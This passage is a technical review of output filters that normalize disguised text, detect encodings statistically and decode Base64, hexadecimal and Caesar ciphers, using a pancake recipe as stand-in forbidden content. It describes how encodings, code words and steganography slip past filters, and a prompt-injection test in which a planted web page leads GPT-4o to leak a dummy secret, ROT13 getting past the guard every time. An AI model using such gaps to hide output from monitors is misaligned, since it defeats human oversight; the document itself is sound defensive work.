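The normalizer is designed not to restore missing Polish marks, because the original spelling is ambiguous. Without its mark, "łaska" (grace) becomes "laska" (a walking stick), and only the context shows which the writer meant. A language model that rewrites the text could use that context.

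These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers generated the disguises themselves and wrote the normalizer to undo the same kinds, which they call a "partly closed loop". They also trained Baszta on three of the disguises (look-alikes, digit spelling and missing marks). Normalization helped most with the two single disguises absent from training, inserted spaces and repeated characters, which had also changed the most labels before normalization. A classifier with no such training might therefore benefit more overall. The test set contains no model outputs and almost no harmless prompts, so it can't measure how many false alarms normalization would add to ordinary answers.

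### Text that normalization damages

NFKC damages mathematical text most. It turns superscripts into ordinary characters, so "10⁵" becomes "105". It also writes out fractions, so "1½ cups" of milk in a recipe becomes "11/2 cups". The Unicode Consortium says that programs must not apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, and that some mathematical characters differ in meaning, not only in style. A pancake filter would classify either version of the recipe correctly, but a user who received the normalized text would get the wrong amount of milk.

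NFKC leaves ASCII source code unchanged, but the later steps can damage it. Digit reversal can rename variables, and standardizing spaces can change how a Python program runs, because Python uses indentation to group lines. Some of these changes could also confuse a classifier that looks for harmful code, which is another reason to classify the original.

Replacing look-alike letters can corrupt text in languages that use those letters. The Russian word for rice, "рис", contains two letters that resemble Latin "p" and "c", and swapping them leaves a word in two alphabets. Replacing letters only in words that mix scripts avoids this, but it misses some disguises, because a few English words, such as "scope", have look-alikes made entirely of Cyrillic letters. A mixed-script test also misses mathematical letters, which Unicode counts as common to all scripts, though running NFKC first turns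 them into ordinary letters. Names such as "Toys-Я-Us" mix scripts legitimately, so mixed scripts alone are weak grounds for blocking an answer.

Some emoji need zero-width or tag characters, which Metere describes as having no legitimate use. That description is true of most English prose. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, and the emoji for a female cook consists of a woman and a frying pan held together by a zero-width joiner. Deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures. This makes little difference to a classifier, but users would notice it in the assistant's answers.

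In some languages, an invisible character can change the meaning of a word. A Persian example word in the standard on security mechanisms means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. Malayalam and Sinhala also need such characters to spell certain words, including the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka". The Unicode Consortium defines the letter contexts in which a program should allow these characters in identifiers. A normalizer could use the same rules to keep them in Persian words and delete them between Latin letters.

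Visible accents present a similar choice. NFKC keeps them, so removing accents added to disguise English words takes a separate step. In French, however, "pâte" means batter and "pâté" is a meat paste, and both become "pate" without accents. A filter looking for pancake batter could then flag a recipe for chicken liver pâté. Stripping accents only from text that a language detector identifies as English would avoid most such errors, though heavily disguised text may mislead the detector.

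## Telling encoded text from plain language

Text in Base64 or a cipher stays encoded after its characters are normalized, so a filter has to detect it before dealing with it. A detector needs only a description of ordinary language, so it can flag an unreadable string even when nobody knows the rule needed to decode it. The guard models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely flagged unreadable strings.

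Most detectors rely on simple statistics. The table gives three statistics, before and after several transformations, for a line from a pancake recipe: "Whisk the flour, eggs and milk into a smooth batter, then fry it in butter until both sides are golden." They are calculated from the line's 81 letters, in lower case and without spaces or punctuation. The row for random letters gives the expected averages.

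| Form | Characters | Entropy (bits per character) | Index of coincidence | Share of the ten commonest English letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81 | 4.01 | 0.059 | 74% |
| Reversed | 81 | 4.01 | 0.059 | 74% |
| ROT13 | 81 | 4.01 | 0.059 | 42% |
| Random letters | 81 | about 4.5 | 0.038 | 38% |
| Hexadecimal | 162 | 3.06 | 0.176 | – |
| Base64 | 108 | 4.89 | 0.028 | – |

### Permitted characters and length

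The simplest test is whether a run of characters follows the rules of a known encoding. Hexadecimal uses only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, and its length is always even. Base64 uses upper- and lower-case letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash, and padding brings its length to a multiple of four.

Short words can fit these rules by accident. "Facade" is valid hexadecimal, and "pancakes" is valid Base64. This becomes rare as the string gets longer. The chance that 16 characters drawn at random from the lower-case letters and digits are all hexadecimal symbols is (16/36)¹⁶, or about 2 in a million.

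A strict length rule can also miss real encodings, because some programs leave out the padding. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes the answer `QU1aTg`, which is Base64 for "AMZN" without its two final equals signs. A detector should accept unpadded Base64 too.

### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a text uses its characters. If character i makes up a share pᵢ of the text, the entropy in bits per character is:

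H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In "pancakes", the letter "a" makes up a quarter of the text, and the other six letters make up an eighth each. The entropy is therefore ¼ × 2 + 6 × ⅛ × 3 = 2.75 bits.

Base64 uses a wider range of characters than English does, so the recipe line's entropy rises from 4.01 to 4.89 bits per character. But a filter that flags text above 4.5 bits would miss hexadecimal completely, because hexadecimal has only 16 symbols and can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The letters of a long English text have about 4.2. The recipe line falls to 3.06 bits in hexadecimal because the code for every lower-case letter begins with a 6 or a 7.

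Entropy is also of little use for short strings. A string of n characters can't have more than log₂ n bits per character, so a 12-character string can't exceed 3.6. `cGFuY2FrZXM=`, the Base64 encoding of "pancakes", has 3.42 bits per character, less than the recipe line in plain English. Dividing by the maximum for the length doesn't help much, because the Base64 string scores 95% and "pancakes" 92%.

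Metere's monitor for AI agents uses the amount of suspicious text as well as its entropy. A Base64 string of n characters can carry at most 6n bits, so the 108 characters of the recipe line can carry 648 bits, or 81 letters at 8 bits each. The monitor counts its estimate of the bits sent toward a limit for each destination. The running total lets the monitor respond to a message split into strings that are each too short to judge alone.

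### Index of coincidence

The index of coincidence, which the American codebreaker William Friedman introduced, is the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. If letter i appears nᵢ times among n letters, the formula in lecture notes from the University of Regina is:

I = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The letter "t" appears 11 times in the recipe line, so it contributes 11 × 10 = 110 matching pairs. All the letters together contribute 382 of the 81 × 80 = 6,480 possible pairs, a share of 0.059. The share is about 0.067 for long English texts and 0.038 for random letters. A declassified paper from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, calls random text "flat" and text with uneven statistics "rough".

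A simple substitution always replaces a letter with the same other letter, so letters that matched before still match afterwards and the index doesn't change. ROT13 is a simple substitution, so its row in the table has the same index as plain English. The index falls when a cipher changes its substitution from one letter to the next. A worked example from Northern Kentucky University treats an index of 0.044, in a text of 491 letters, as a sign of such a cipher.

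The test needs enough text to be reliable. In *Language Statistics*, Pommerening cut a novel into 2,000 pieces of 100 letters and compared them with random strings of the same length. The English pieces scored 0.064 on average and the random strings 0.040. Nearly all the English pieces scored above a threshold that only 5% of the random strings exceeded. When the pieces were 26 letters long, only half of the English ones scored above a threshold set the same way.

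A detector must also compare the index of coincidence with the value expected for the right alphabet. Random hexadecimal digits have an index of 1/16, or 0.0625, which a program designed for 26 letters would misclassify as English.

### Letter frequencies and language identification

ROT13 changes which letters are common, so a test of letter frequencies can detect it. *Some Statistical Properties of Languages* (Pommerening, 1999) describes a test that Friedman proposed in 1918. The test counts the letters E, T, O, A, N, I, R, S, H and D, which make up 73.9% of average English text but 38.5% of random letters. In the recipe line, they make up 60 of the 81 letters. After ROT13, the count drops to 34, close to the random level.

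For ten-letter strings, a threshold that passes 97.6% of English also passes 32.9% of random strings. At 20 letters, a similar threshold passes about 10% of random strings.

A finer version uses the frequency of every letter. For each letter in the string, it multiplies that letter's share of English text by 26, then multiplies the results together:

λ = (26 × p₁) × (26 × p₂) × … × (26 × pₙ)

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a string's letters are in English with how probable they are in random text. Multiplying the ratios for each letter in "pancakes" gives about 3.1, which slightly favours English. For `cnapnxrf`, the same word in ROT13, the result is about 0.08, so the string is about 12 times as likely in random text as in English. The rare "x" accounts for most of the difference.

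Neither test can detect reversed text, because it contains the same letters. A program has to look at letter pairs to detect it. The words of the recipe line contain "th" four times and never contain "ht", and reversing the text swaps those counts.

Letter frequencies are also poor at separating languages. Nine of the ten commonest letters in Pommerening's German list are on his English list too. Language-identification programs usually rely on short letter sequences and report a confidence for each language they know:

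P(language | text) = P(text | language) × P(language) / P(text)

P(text) is the sum of the numerator over all the languages the program covers, so the confidences always add up to 100%, even if the text fits none of those languages. For example, a cipher string might have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the program's Welsh model and 10⁻⁴³ under its English model. If the program covers only these two languages and gives them equal prior probabilities, it reports Welsh with 99.9% confidence. High confidence therefore doesn't show that the text is plain language, though low confidence is still a reason to look more closely. The text's probability under the top-ranked language, adjusted for length, is a better guide.

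### Perplexity and characters per token

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For N tokens, with natural logarithms, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) defines it as:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Text in an unfamiliar cipher should have a high perplexity because the model can't predict what comes next.

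Some encodings are easy to predict, however. Binary code contains only zeros and ones, so if each digit is one token, a model that has picked up the pattern should have a perplexity of about 2 or less, far below that of ordinary prose. A detector that flags only high perplexity would miss this text, so it needs a lower limit as well.

An operator should set the limits on perplexity and compressibility using model outputs, because these differ from human writing. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) used GPT-2, a small, early language model, to measure the perplexity of 200 samples. The average was 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text, with a wide spread in both. But the machine text compressed less, with gzip shrinking it to 59% of its size and the human text to 54%. A compressibility limit that suits human prompts might therefore raise more false alarms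 on model outputs.

A signal that takes less computation comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model reads it. Tokenizers give common words their own tokens and break unfamiliar strings into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters by the number of tokens. In its example, GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts a 613-character English text into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a shift cipher, the same text takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for separating encoded text from plain language with that tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token.

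The two researchers, who work at the software company JFrog, tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five transformed copies of each: Base64, binary, a shift cipher, reversed text and digits in place of letters. The method was 99.7% to 99.9% accurate with four tokenizers. Perplexity under three small language models didn't clearly separate plain prompts from transformed ones, but combining it with the number of characters per token did.

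These accuracies are probably a little optimistic, since Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen each threshold on the same prompts they then scored. Also, about 84% of the test items were transformed, so the overall figure gives little weight to false alarms. The results for individual transformations give a better idea of the false alarm rate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for each of four transformations when tested against the plain prompts. The identical figures suggest that the same plain prompts were wrongly flagged each time. If so, the false alarm rate was about 0.8%.

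The study tested only prompts. Language model answers contain more code, tables and web addresses, so the same threshold could give a different false alarm rate on answers.

An answer can also mix plain and encoded text. If 400 tokens of English average 4.8 characters per token and 50 tokens of cipher text average 2.1, the whole answer averages 4.5 and passes easily. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window, which applies the test to every run of, say, five tokens. They report that strings of about three tokens are long enough to detect. But a 500-token answer contains 496 five-token windows, and each could cause a false alarm. Even if 1 in 10,000 harmless windows were flagged, independently of the others, about 5% of harmless answers of that length would be flagged.

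### Classifiers of cipher type

Researchers who study historical manuscripts have trained programs to recognize which cipher produced a text. The best known is the Neural Cipher Identifier, or NCID. Leierzopf, Kopal and colleagues trained it on English books encrypted with 55 classical ciphers, plus plain text as a 56th class (*A Massive Machine-Learning Approach For Classical Cipher Type Detection Using Feature Engineering*). Their best network identified the right class from 100 characters 80.24% of the time, compared with under 2% for guessing.

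The network receives statistics about the text rather than the text itself. These include the index of coincidence, scores for letter pairs, and tests designed for particular ciphers. Leierzopf and colleagues tried 28 kinds of statistic, adding one at a time and keeping those that improved the result. The best set of 20 includes the index of coincidence but leaves out entropy and chi-square, which measures how well letter frequencies fit English. Both may be useful alone, but they presumably added little to the other statistics.

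*Enhancing Classical Cipher Type Detection* (Bastian, Esslinger and colleagues, 2025) compared a later version of NCID with general language models on 61 classes, including five cipher machines from the Second World War. NCID was right 75.82% of the time and GPT-4o 19.3%, though NCID had an advantage because some of its texts were up to ten times as long. Counting any guess within the correct one of 12 families as right raised NCID's score to 93.52%. GPT-4o reached 46.7% when it chose between 12 ciphers, one from each family. Newer language models may do better, but a small trained program is also much faster.

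For an output filter, NCID's main weakness is its fixed list of classes. It has no class for Base64 or hexadecimal, and it assigns any unfamiliar cipher to one of its existing classes. Bastian and colleagues don't expect the approach to work on modern encryption, which leaves far fewer statistical traces. They also say that texts much shorter than 100 characters don't contain enough information to identify the cipher.

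A filter can flag encoded text by detecting that it isn't meaningful, without identifying the exact cipher. *Machine learning for text classification in classical cryptography* tested a similar task. Its classifiers sorted text into four types, including meaningful English and kinds of gibberish, with over 90% accuracy. Gibberish that imitates English was harder to distinguish from real English.

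### Combining the signals

Each statistic fails on some kind of text, but they fail on different kinds. A program could combine them for each stretch of an English answer as follows:

1. If the characters and length fit hexadecimal, Base64 or another known encoding, and the stretch is too long for this to be chance, treat it as encoded.
2. If it consists of ordinary letters, compute the index of coincidence. A value near 0.038 suggests random letters or a cipher that keeps changing its substitution.
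3. If the index is close to English but the letter frequencies are not, the text is probably a simple substitution or another language. A language identifier may settle which.
4. If the letter frequencies also fit English but the letter pairs don't, someone has probably reversed or rearranged the text.
5. If everything fits, the text is probably English, at least on the surface.

The program classifies the recipe line correctly in every form in the table. It identifies the hexadecimal and Base64 versions at the first step, the ROT13 version at the third, where 42% is far below the 74% expected of English, and the reversed version at the fourth. For ordinary prose, the program should also check for spaces, since 81 letters in a row are suspicious whatever the letter frequencies.

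The later steps need roughly 100 letters to be reliable. For shorter text, the program has to rely mainly on permitted characters and characters per token, or try its decoders and check whether any of the output is readable.

### Harmless text that looks encoded

Some ordinary content is encoded or has the same statistics as encoded text. AWS lists product codes, technical documentation and code examples as likely causes of false alarms and recommends including them in tests.

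| Harmless text | Why a detector may flag it | What may identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, such as a file's checksum | Hexadecimal characters, even length | A standard length, often 64 digits |
| Access token | Mostly Base64 characters, high entropy | A known prefix or layout |
| Product code | Mixed letters and digits, short tokens | The format of the company's own catalogue |
| Compressed file or image | Base64 characters, high entropy | A recognizable file header after decoding |
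| Gene sequence | No spaces, very low entropy | Only the letters A, C, G and T |
| Text in a rare language | Poor fit with English, short tokens | A language identifier trained on that language |

None of these marks proves that a string is harmless. A string that looks like a 64-digit hash can hold 32 letters of text, enough for a line of a recipe. A gene sequence can also encode any message, using its four letters to store two bits each, so "pancakes" would take 32 gene letters.

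Decoding resolves some of these cases. A real hash converts to 32 effectively random bytes, and the chance that all of them are printable characters is (95/256)³², or about 2 in 100 trillion. If the result is readable, the string was almost certainly encoded text. If it isn't, the string could be a hash or encrypted text, which statistical tests can't tell apart.

Languages need different treatment because false alarms would disadvantage their speakers. Zychlinski and Kainan found that Chinese and Arabic score like transformed English on their measure. To fix this, they add GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks a single Chinese character into several fragments. They decode each fragment separately, add up the lengths and divide by the length of the original text. The result is 1 for English, encoded or not, and higher for Chinese and Arabic. This identifies the script, but it doesn't show whether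 a Chinese text is encoded. It also wouldn't help with a rare language in Latin letters, such as Zulu.

These look-alikes are more common in some products than in others. A programming assistant, for example, is likely to print hashes far more often than a cooking assistant. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on the product's own answers.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 conceals forbidden content, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million outputs:

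- 100 conceal something, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 do not, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or 0.94%. In general, if a share π of outputs conceals something, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of correct flags is:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be right in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or roughly 1 in 10,500 harmless outputs. The rate inferred for the characters-per-token test is 0.8%, more than 80 times higher. Pommerening does the same calculation for ten-letter strings. When English and random strings are equally common, a quarter of the strings that pass as English are random, and that share would rise if English were rarer.

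Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false flags if their errors were independent. With the rates above, both would flag about 90 of the 100 concealing outputs and only 100 of the others, so 47% of the joint flags would be right. But real detectors don't make independent errors. For example, an access token has high entropy and a tokenizer also splits it into short pieces, so detectors based on either signal would flag it.

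A detector of encoded text also can't determine whether the content is forbidden. If a programmer asks for a greeting in Base64, the detector correctly flags the answer as encoded, but the flag is a false alarm for the content policy. Better statistics can't remove these errors, so a flag is more useful as a reason to try decoding the text than as grounds for blocking it.

### Fluent text with a second meaning

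Private codes built from ordinary words leave much weaker statistical traces. Replacing "pancakes" with "umbrellas" in a recipe barely changes its letter frequencies or entropy, though the odd sentences may have high perplexity.

Some evidence suggests that hidden messages disturb fluent text in this way. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) compared texts that carried hidden messages with paraphrases of those texts. A perplexity-based score was 0.31 higher on average for the texts with messages. But a filter normally has no paraphrase for comparison, and an average difference within pairs doesn't show that a fixed threshold would work on single texts.

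Carefully chosen code words can remove even this trace. Suppose the user and the model agree that "waffle" means "pancake" and "waffle iron" means "frying pan". The answer is then an ordinary waffle recipe, and a user who wants waffles could receive exactly the same text. Any statistic computed from the text alone is the same for both answers, so no threshold can flag one and pass the other. Only information from outside the answer, such as the earlier conversation, can distinguish them.

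## Decoding the standard encodings

A detector can show that part of an answer looks encoded, but the filter has to decode that part to find out whether it is a pancake recipe. The decoding itself is easy for public encodings, because most programming languages have functions that reverse them. The harder part is deciding which stretches of text to decode and which results to trust. A decoder can do this in four steps:

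1. Find candidate spans, meaning stretches of text that could be encoded.
2. Run every decoder on a list on each span.
3. Discard results that don't look like text.
4. Send the original answer and every surviving version to the harm classifier.

### Finding candidate spans

A program finds candidates by searching for the pattern that each encoding leaves. The table shows the word "egg" in seven encodings.

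| Encoding | "egg" | Pattern to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | `ZWdn` | Letters, digits, plus signs and slashes, sometimes with equals signs at the end |
| Base32 | `MVTWO===` | Capital letters and the digits 2 to 7, sometimes with equals signs at the end |
| Hexadecimal | `656767` | An even number of the symbols 0–9 and a–f |
| Binary | `01100101 01100111 01100111` | Zeros and ones in groups of eight |
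| Decimal character codes | `101 103 103` | Separate numbers, mostly between 32 and 126 |
| Web-address encoding | `%65%67%67` | Percent signs, each with two hexadecimal symbols |
| HTML character references | `&#101;&#103;&#103;` | An ampersand, a number or name, and a semicolon |

Programs often break long Base64 strings into lines, so the decoder should join the lines first. It should also accept a common variant of Base64 that uses hyphens and underscores in place of plus signs and slashes. If the model writes a letter directly before the string, the search can mistake that letter for part of the string. Base64 works in groups of four characters, so one extra letter at the front scrambles everything after it. The decoder can handle this by trying each of the first four characters as the starting point, since one of them will line up with the real groups.

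Earlier cleaning steps can damage encoded text before it is decoded. In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, Cory and Küpper (2026) prepare web traffic so they can search it for personal data. They first undo URL encoding, which can turn plus signs into spaces, and then try Base64. In a chat answer, that order could split a Base64 string at every plus sign, so an output filter should look for Base64 before changing plus signs.

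The published algorithm for DecipherGuard, the prompt filter that Yang and colleagues built around Llama Guard, passes the whole prompt to the Base64 decoder without first searching for the encoded span. This suits a test in which the entire prompt is encoded, but a model's answer may well begin with plain English, such as "Here is your recipe:", before the encoded text.

The program also needs a minimum length for candidates. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt filter that slides a four-character window over the text and looks for Base64 characters. Taken literally, its formula accepts any four letters in a row, so a decoder that followed it would try to decode most English words. The paper's software may be stricter.

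### Why "pancakes" is a trap

The word "pancakes" is valid Base64, so a decoder will accept it. Each of its eight characters stands for six bits, so the word decodes to the six bytes A5 A9 DC 6A 47 AC in hexadecimal. A filter searching for "pancakes" would miss it if it first replaced the word with those bytes.

The decoder can avoid this mistake by checking whether the result is valid UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes. In UTF-8, a byte between 80 and BF can only continue a character that an earlier byte began. A5 lies in that range and comes first, so the result can't be UTF-8 text. Every lower-case word that begins with a letter from "g" to "v" fails this check for the same reason.

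Other words pass the check. For example, "dish" decodes to `v+!`, which is valid UTF-8 and contains only ordinary printable characters. The table shows the output of two decoders on four spans.

| Span | Decoded as Base64 | Decoded as hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| `cGFuY2FrZXM=` | `pancakes` | Not hexadecimal |
| `70616e63616b6573` | Not valid UTF-8 | `pancakes` |
| `pancakes` | Not valid UTF-8 | Not hexadecimal |
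| `dish` | `v+!` | Not hexadecimal |

The hexadecimal string also fits the Base64 pattern, as every hexadecimal string does if the decoder accepts missing padding. A program that stopped at the first matching pattern might try Base64, fail, and never try hexadecimal. The program should therefore run every decoder whose pattern fits.

Accidents like "dish" become rarer as spans get longer. If the decoded bytes were random, the chance that all three bytes from a four-character span were printable ASCII would be (95/256)³, or about 5%. For a 16-character span, which decodes to 12 bytes, the chance would be about 7 in a million. But a minimum of 16 characters would miss `cGFuY2FrZXM=`, which has only 12. One compromise is to decode short spans too, but keep the result only if it contains a dictionary word or a word from the filter's own list.

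Cory and Küpper decode a span only if it matches a strict pattern and gives mostly printable UTF-8. A harm filter can be more lenient, because wrongly accepting a result only adds some nonsense to a copy of the answer, and the guard models that Zhang and colleagues tested almost never flagged nonsense. But if the filter wrongly rejects a result, it can let a recipe through. For example, a strict UTF-8 check rejects `Y3LqcGU=`, which is "crêpe" in Latin-1, an older way of storing accented letters. One wrong character in a long Base64 string can also produce an invalid byte while the rest of the recipe stays readable. It seems better to try a few older character sets and to accept results that are mostly, rather than entirely, printable.

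### Trying all 25 shifts

A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. There are only 25 possible shifts, so the program can try them all, including ROT13, which is a shift of 13.

The program undoes each possible shift and scores how closely the result resembles English. The score can be the likelihood ratio from the previous section, which compares how probable the letters are in English and in random text. For the recipe line about whisking flour, eggs and milk, with every letter moved three places, the correct shift scores about 3 trillion and every wrong one scores less than a millionth.

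The result is much less certain for a single word. Moving each letter of "pancakes" forward three places gives `sdqfdnhv`. Moving the letters back gives "pancakes", which scores 3.1. But moving them one place further forward gives "tergeoiw", which scores about 45 because it has two e's, a "t" and other common letters, so the program would pick the wrong answer.

A dictionary would identify the right shift in this case but not in every case, since "cold" moved three places is "frog", which is also a word. For short strings, the program can keep the few best-scoring shifts and run the classifier on each. "Pancakes" has the second-highest score of the 26 versions, so keeping two would be enough here.

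DecipherGuard scores the versions with a language-identification program. Yang and colleagues describe a function that produces every shifted version of the prompt and keeps the most English-like of the 26, including the unshifted text. Each shift has to start from the original string, but the loop printed in their paper shifts the already shifted text again, which would reach only 13 of the 25 shifts.

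The best-scoring of the 26 versions may still not be English, so the program also needs a minimum score. Without one, it could replace a Dutch answer with a shifted version that happened to contain more letters common in English.

The search took 37 milliseconds per prompt in DecipherGuard, compared with 0.2 for Base64, because it reruns the language identifier for every shift. Scoring by letter frequency should be much faster, because shifting a text only shifts its letter counts. The program can count the letters once and compare the counts with English letter frequencies at each of the 25 shifts.

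### Classifying every surviving version

Suppose the cooking assistant writes `Tonight, make this dish: cGFuY2FrZXM=`. With a minimum length of four characters, the Base64 search finds five candidates. "Tonight", "make" and "this" don't decode to valid UTF-8, and "dish" decodes to `v+!`, which isn't a word. Only the last candidate decodes to readable text, so the classifier receives the original answer and a decoded version, "Tonight, make this dish: pancakes".

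Putting the decoded text back where it was lets the classifier assess it in context. "Pancakes" alone could come from a menu, and a list of decoded ingredients might look harmless without the instructions around it. If several spans each have more than one plausible reading, the number of versions multiplies, so three spans with two readings each give eight. Writing each span's possible readings side by side in one copy avoids this but makes the text harder to read.

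As with normalization, the classifier should receive the original text as well as the decoded text. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a prompt filter that passes both to later stages. Cory and Küpper also keep both and trace each finding to its position in the original message. An output filter that did the same could show a reviewer which part of an answer led to a block.

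Ahmed and colleagues add the word "DECODED" to text that their program has decoded. A marker like this indicates that someone had encoded the passage, which may be useful evidence for the classifier. However, if most of the marked examples in its training data are harmful, the classifier may learn to flag text just for having the marker. The training data should therefore include harmless decoded text with the same marker.

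Ahmed and colleagues' system also shows why decoding matters for very small classifiers. It uses a 33-million-parameter model to turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, then classifies the numbers. According to the team, Base64 prompts produce numbers similar to those of harmless prompts, so the classifier can't detect them reliably without decoding. With the decoder, they report that it caught every Base64 prompt in their test.

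### What decoding added in DecipherGuard

Yang and colleagues measured how much a decoder improves a larger guard model, Llama Guard 3, on prompts. DecipherGuard tries Base64 first. If that fails, it identifies the language, sends Zulu text to an online translation service, and runs the shift search on everything else.

The researchers took 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections and rewrote each one in ten ways, which gave 18,790 transformed prompts. For harmless text they used 2,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The decoder was built to undo only three of the ten rewrites: Base64, a Caesar cipher and Zulu. The other seven changed the wording or presentation of the request.

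They also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 of the transformed prompts. The table shows how often each version blocked transformed prompts. The false alarm rates are calculated from the paper's combined score, which is the square root of the product of the block rate and the share of harmless prompts that passed.

| Version | Transformed prompts blocked | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
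| With the decoder | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

The decoder alone added 18.58 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone added 34.66 points according to these results, although the paper's introduction gives 34.02.

The decoder's gain is close to the maximum possible. Llama Guard blocked about 82% of the same harmful prompts in plain English, so perfect decoding would raise its block rate on the three encoded forms to about that level. This would add roughly 20 points to the average over all ten forms. The decoder seems to have achieved about nine-tenths of that gain, if it had little effect on the other seven forms.

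After Llama Guard was fine-tuned, the decoder added only 1.74 points. But the classifier may have learned to flag Base64 regardless of its content, because all 940 training prompts were harmful, including the encoded ones. The test could not reveal this because none of the 2,000 harmless prompts was encoded, so it doesn't show that a developer can train the classifier and skip the decoder. A decoder avoids the problem by giving the guard the decoded text to classify.

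Yang and colleagues also report the complete system's results for each encoded form. The blocking rate rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for Base64, from 4.84% to 84.91% for the Caesar cipher, and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu. The final Base64 rate is higher than Llama Guard's rate on plain text, so fine-tuning must account for part of it. Reversing a Caesar cipher with the correct shift restores the text as exactly as decoding Base64 does, so the lower Caesar rate suggests that the system sometimes failed to find the correct shift. The Zulu result depends on translation quality, which a later section covers.

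### A test on encodings left off the list

DecipherGuard had a separate branch for each of the three encoded forms in that test. The results therefore can't show what happens with a held-out encoding, one that a decoder's designers did not provide for.

Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this on outputs in *The Framing Gap*. They gave an agent (a language model that can use tools) a dummy secret and permission to send it to only one address. The agent had to summarize a web page that contained instructions to send the secret elsewhere, sometimes in disguise. No real data was at risk, because the agent's tools only recorded what it tried to send.

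One guard searched each outgoing message for the exact secret. The other removed separators, decoded Base64 and hexadecimal, and reversed the text before searching for it. The table shows how often GPT-4o leaked the secret in 20 trials of each form. The first row covers the plain secret and five disguises that the decoding guard could undo.

| Form of the secret | No guard | Exact search | Decoding, then search |
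|---|---|---|---|
| Six forms the decoding guard covers | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ROT13 (held out) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar shift of three (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the three held-out forms | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The exact search stopped only the leaks in plain text. Decoding stopped every leak in the forms it covered, but Rahman and Kim don't count this as a discovery, because they had written the guard to decode those forms.

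The decoding guard stopped no leaks on the held-out encodings. The 33.3% leak rate is the average of one encoding that leaked every time and two that never leaked, with or without the guard, so it would change with a different choice of encodings.

Rahman and Kim then checked whether GPT-4o could produce the encodings. When asked directly, it wrote the secret correctly every time in reversed text, ROT13, the Caesar shift, Base64 and hexadecimal, but failed all ten attempts at Base32. This inability explains why nothing leaked in Base32. The model could write the Caesar shift, so nothing leaked there because it didn't follow the planted instructions. The guard had no protection against the Caesar shift, so the 0% leak rate isn't evidence that it would stop a secret encoded that way.

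These conditions were easier than a harm filter's because the guard was checking for a known, exact string and could identify a correct decoding with certainty. A pancake filter has to determine whether the decoded text is readable and then whether it is a recipe, and it can make mistakes at both steps.

What each system can decode depends heavily on which encodings its designers thought of. DecipherGuard tries all 25 letter shifts, which would cover ROT13, an encoding that got past Rahman and Kim's guard every time. Their guard decodes hexadecimal and backwards text, for which DecipherGuard has no branch. A decoder's test results on the encodings it was built to handle are therefore very weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

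### Whether extending the list is enough

An operator can easily add missing decoders for public encodings. A ROT13 decoder takes a line or two of code, and many programming languages include a Base32 decoder. A list of a few dozen encodings would probably cover most of the public ones that people use, and testing each one takes little effort.

The operator can also decide which decoders to add first by how well the model writes each encoding. Encodings it writes perfectly are more urgent than those it can't write. The order needs revision whenever the operator changes the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may well be able to write Base32.

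The main weakness of this approach is that nobody can close a gap until someone discovers it, and an encoded answer that passes the filter produces no alert. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, concludes from a public competition that different disguises need their own normalizing steps and that defences need regular updates.

An operator can shorten the delay by recording every span that looks encoded but no decoder can read. Many will be hashes or access tokens, but a group of similar strings that are neither may point to a missing decoder. It also helps to leave some encodings out while building the decoder and then test on them, as Rahman and Kim did. Once the designers add those encodings to the list, they need new ones for the next test.

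An unreadable span can also affect how a classifier judges the text around it. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a program that prepares software packages for a language model to check for malware. In one example, a package contained compressed data in Base64. The program could not decompress the data, so it shortened the string. The model's malice score for the file then rose from 0.3 to 0.9. This is a single case, and the surrounding code was also suspicious, but it suggests that a filter should also classify a copy of the text without the unreadable span.

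Trying more decoders produces more accidental matches. If each decoder turned 1 in 1,000 harmless answers into what looked like text, 30 decoders would do this to about 3% of them. Most of the resulting text would be harmless nonsense, so the false alarm rate should rise by much less than 3 percentage points, but the classifier would have more versions to check.

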